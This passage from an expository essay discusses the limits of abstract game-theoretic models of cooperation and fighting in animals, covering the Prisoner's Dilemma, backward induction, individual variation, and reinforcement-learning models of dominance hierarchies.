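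Other readers have been less severe. Zollman reviewed *Explaining Altruism*, Arnold's 2008 book on the subject, and found its arguments too unconvincing to support such strong claims. *Twenty Years on* (2000) acknowledges that Axelrod's results are somewhat sensitive to his assumptions, but describes his work and what followed it as a valuable general framework for studying when cooperation is advantageous.

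In his 1984 book *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod acknowledged that his game left out talk between the players, the influence of third parties and uncertainty about what the other player had done. He wrote that nobody should make an important decision without considering such things, but that an analysis without them can clarify features of a situation that its details would hide.

*ABM Perspectives* describes how an abstract model can be useful in more than one field. Axelrod and Scott Bennett had built a model of how countries choose sides and validated it on the alignments of 17 European nations in the Second World War. Economists who heard Axelrod present it suggested applying it to business, where it successfully predicted which computer companies would form alliances. This is a good argument for abstraction, but the model was not the Prisoner's Dilemma. It predicted who would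 side with whom, and the researchers could compare that prediction with the alliances that formed. Eriksson and colleagues find this kind of definite prediction missing from models of cooperation.

Traulsen and Glynatsi (2023), in *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory*, defend simple models by distinguishing understanding from prediction. They report that experimental biologists often ask for a detailed model that is also predictive. Such a model is usually not hard to set up, but analysing it requires extensive simulations, and it typically gives little detailed understanding or connection to other phenomena. They suggest that machine learning may be a better tool than an abstract game when the goal is prediction and there are enough data.

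An analysis of 7,758 papers on evolutionary game theory from 1980 to 2021 found that about a fifth had "cooperation" as a keyword, although the search terms didn't favour it. It notes that much of the field's theory has no immediate relevance to applied research, yet many papers on cooperation begin by claiming an immediate impact on human societies. It suggests that the field could now give more attention to other questions.

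Their defence works best for results about games themselves. For example, the proof that unconditional cooperators can drift into a population of Tit for Tat players holds whatever C and D stand for, but it helps us understand bats only if bats play something like that game.

Even when a model is treated purely as mathematics, its results can depend on which strategies the modeller thought of. Traulsen and Glynatsi call the usual choice of strategies quite arbitrary. A model that leaves out players who punish cooperators may explain why players punish defectors, but it can't explain why such players are absent. Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, found that "ambiguous reciprocity", a class of strategies that modellers generally ignore, undermines cooperation in repeated interactions.

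Traulsen and Glynatsi would prefer to define the set of strategies by a rule, such as "include every strategy that depends only on the previous round". If choices are never random, there are 32 of these, because a player can respond in two ways to each of the four possible results and can open with either move. This stops modellers from picking their favourites, but it still excludes any move other than C or D, such as leaving to find another partner.

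Modellers can also claim that abstract models lead to better questions, whether or not the models are true of any animal. Grodwohl and Parker find it surprising, in hindsight, that such simplified models prompted naturalists to reinterpret their data or start new work. In the blue jay experiment, for example, Clements and Stephens set out to compare the Prisoner's Dilemma with mutualism, and they used the game to determine exactly which rewards to use.

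But the abstract Prisoner's Dilemma seems to have been more useful for making tests more precise than for suggesting other explanations for the behaviour. Leimar and McNamara quote a description of by-product benefits from 1975, six years before Axelrod and Hamilton's paper. They add that ideas about by-products and pseudo-reciprocity have developed mostly through general reasoning about adaptation, with few explicit game models.

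### Letting individuals differ

Leimar and McNamara want models to include more biology, beginning with differences between individuals. They consider it a severe drawback that models often assume these differences away. Individuals would have no reason to assess rivals if all were equally strong, or to try out partners if all were equally helpful.

Variation can also change what a model predicts. Suppose two animals play exactly ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting in the last round is safe because the partner can't respond. If everyone defects in round ten, defecting in round nine is safe too, and so on back to the first round. This argument, called backward induction, seems to rule out cooperation.

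It assumes that all the animals behave alike at each stage. Suppose instead that they differ in when they first defect, and that each also defects from the round after its partner does. There are eleven types, one for each round and one that never defects first. If all eleven are equally common, some of them average:

| First defects in | Average total over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Round 1 | 13.6 |
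| Round 5 | 18.0 |
| Round 9 | 19.5 |
| Never | 19.1 |

The best of the eleven strategies is to cooperate for eight rounds, because many partners are still cooperating and defecting earlier would provoke them to stop. Selection would gradually change the mix of strategies, so the table doesn't show what would evolve. John McNamara, Zoltan Barta and Alasdair Houston showed in 2004 that cooperation can evolve in games with a fixed number of rounds if there is enough variation in behaviour.

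But a modeller can add variation without naming a behaviour. In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023), individuals sometimes play a random strategy instead of the one they inherited. If each player does this 10% of the time, both follow their inherited strategies in 81% of interactions. The individuals now differ, but they still choose only between cooperating and defecting.

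The same is true of some models with more realistic minds. Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, complain that researchers go straight from selection pressures to behaviour and ignore the psychology in between. Some evidence suggests that this matters. Traulsen and Glynatsi report that people in experiments change their strategies very differently from how the models assume. In a dissertation on direct reciprocity, Rossetti argues that theorists often fail to predict which reciprocal strategies people use. In one of her experiments, people playing two games at once could link what they did in one to what happened in the other when this made strategic sense.

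*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) gives its agents some of this psychology. Each agent reasons about what others are thinking, and it can face a new game in every interaction instead of repeating the same dilemma. These agents outcompeted earlier strategies and sustained cooperation in a wider range of conditions. This is an advance on Tit for Tat, which can't be applied to a game that has no C and D. But Eriksson and colleagues' objection still applies, because no one has derived the numeric payoffs from sharing meat or any other act.

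### Small worlds, large worlds and dominance

Adding realistic minds is difficult partly because game theorists traditionally assume very capable ones. An animal in these models starts with correct beliefs about how likely each situation is and updates them perfectly with every observation. The sequential assessment game, in which rivals estimate who is stronger, works this way. Decision theorists call a problem simple enough for this treatment a "small world". In a "large world" there is too much to consider, so a decision-maker has to rely on simpler rules that work reasonably well.

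Dominance hierarchies seem to be a large world. In many social groups, animals fight until each knows which others it should give way to. Five animals can be ranked in 120 ways and ten in about 3.6 million. A perfect reasoner would need to assign a probability to every ranking and consider what each other animal had learned so far.

In recent models, including some of Leimar's own, the animals instead learn from reward. A simple rule of this kind is

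new expectation = old expectation + 0.2 × (result − old expectation).

Suppose an animal initially expects a payoff of 0 from an attack. A win worth 2 raises its expectation to 0.4, and an injury worth −5 lowers it to −1. If half of this change carries over to strangers, an injured animal expects −0.5 from attacking one and may give way to a stranger it could have beaten. Biologists observe this "loser effect", and the corresponding winner effect, in many species but not in all.

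The rule contains numbers that selection can change, such as the 0.2 and the fraction of a lesson that carries over to strangers. A modeller can therefore ask when loser effects should evolve, which the Hawk–Dove table can't address because its animals have no memory. Researchers can also use models of this kind to study how much fighting it takes to form a hierarchy, and whether animals learn by watching others fight. Field biologists and experimenters have studied all of these, so modellers can compare their results with observations. The behaviour is also definite, since an observer can record attacking and giving way.

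The detail that brings these gains also makes the models harder to analyse and less general. Besides V and C, a hierarchy model might need a learning rate, a carry-over fraction, a starting expectation, a group size and a spread of fighting abilities. Testing every combination of just three values for each of these five additions requires 243 sets of simulations, and the modeller still has to guess what happens between those values. Adami and colleagues favour simulations because they can handle cases that equations can't, but consider mathematics crucial for checking them.

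A result that depends on the learning rule may also fail to carry over from one species to another, because rats and wasps, for example, probably learn about rivals differently. Leimar and McNamara expect animal psychology and neuroscience to supply realistic rules, which gives biologists an advantage over modellers who have to invent them. But someone has to work out the rule for each kind of animal, whereas a modeller using the Hawk–Dove table doesn't need one.
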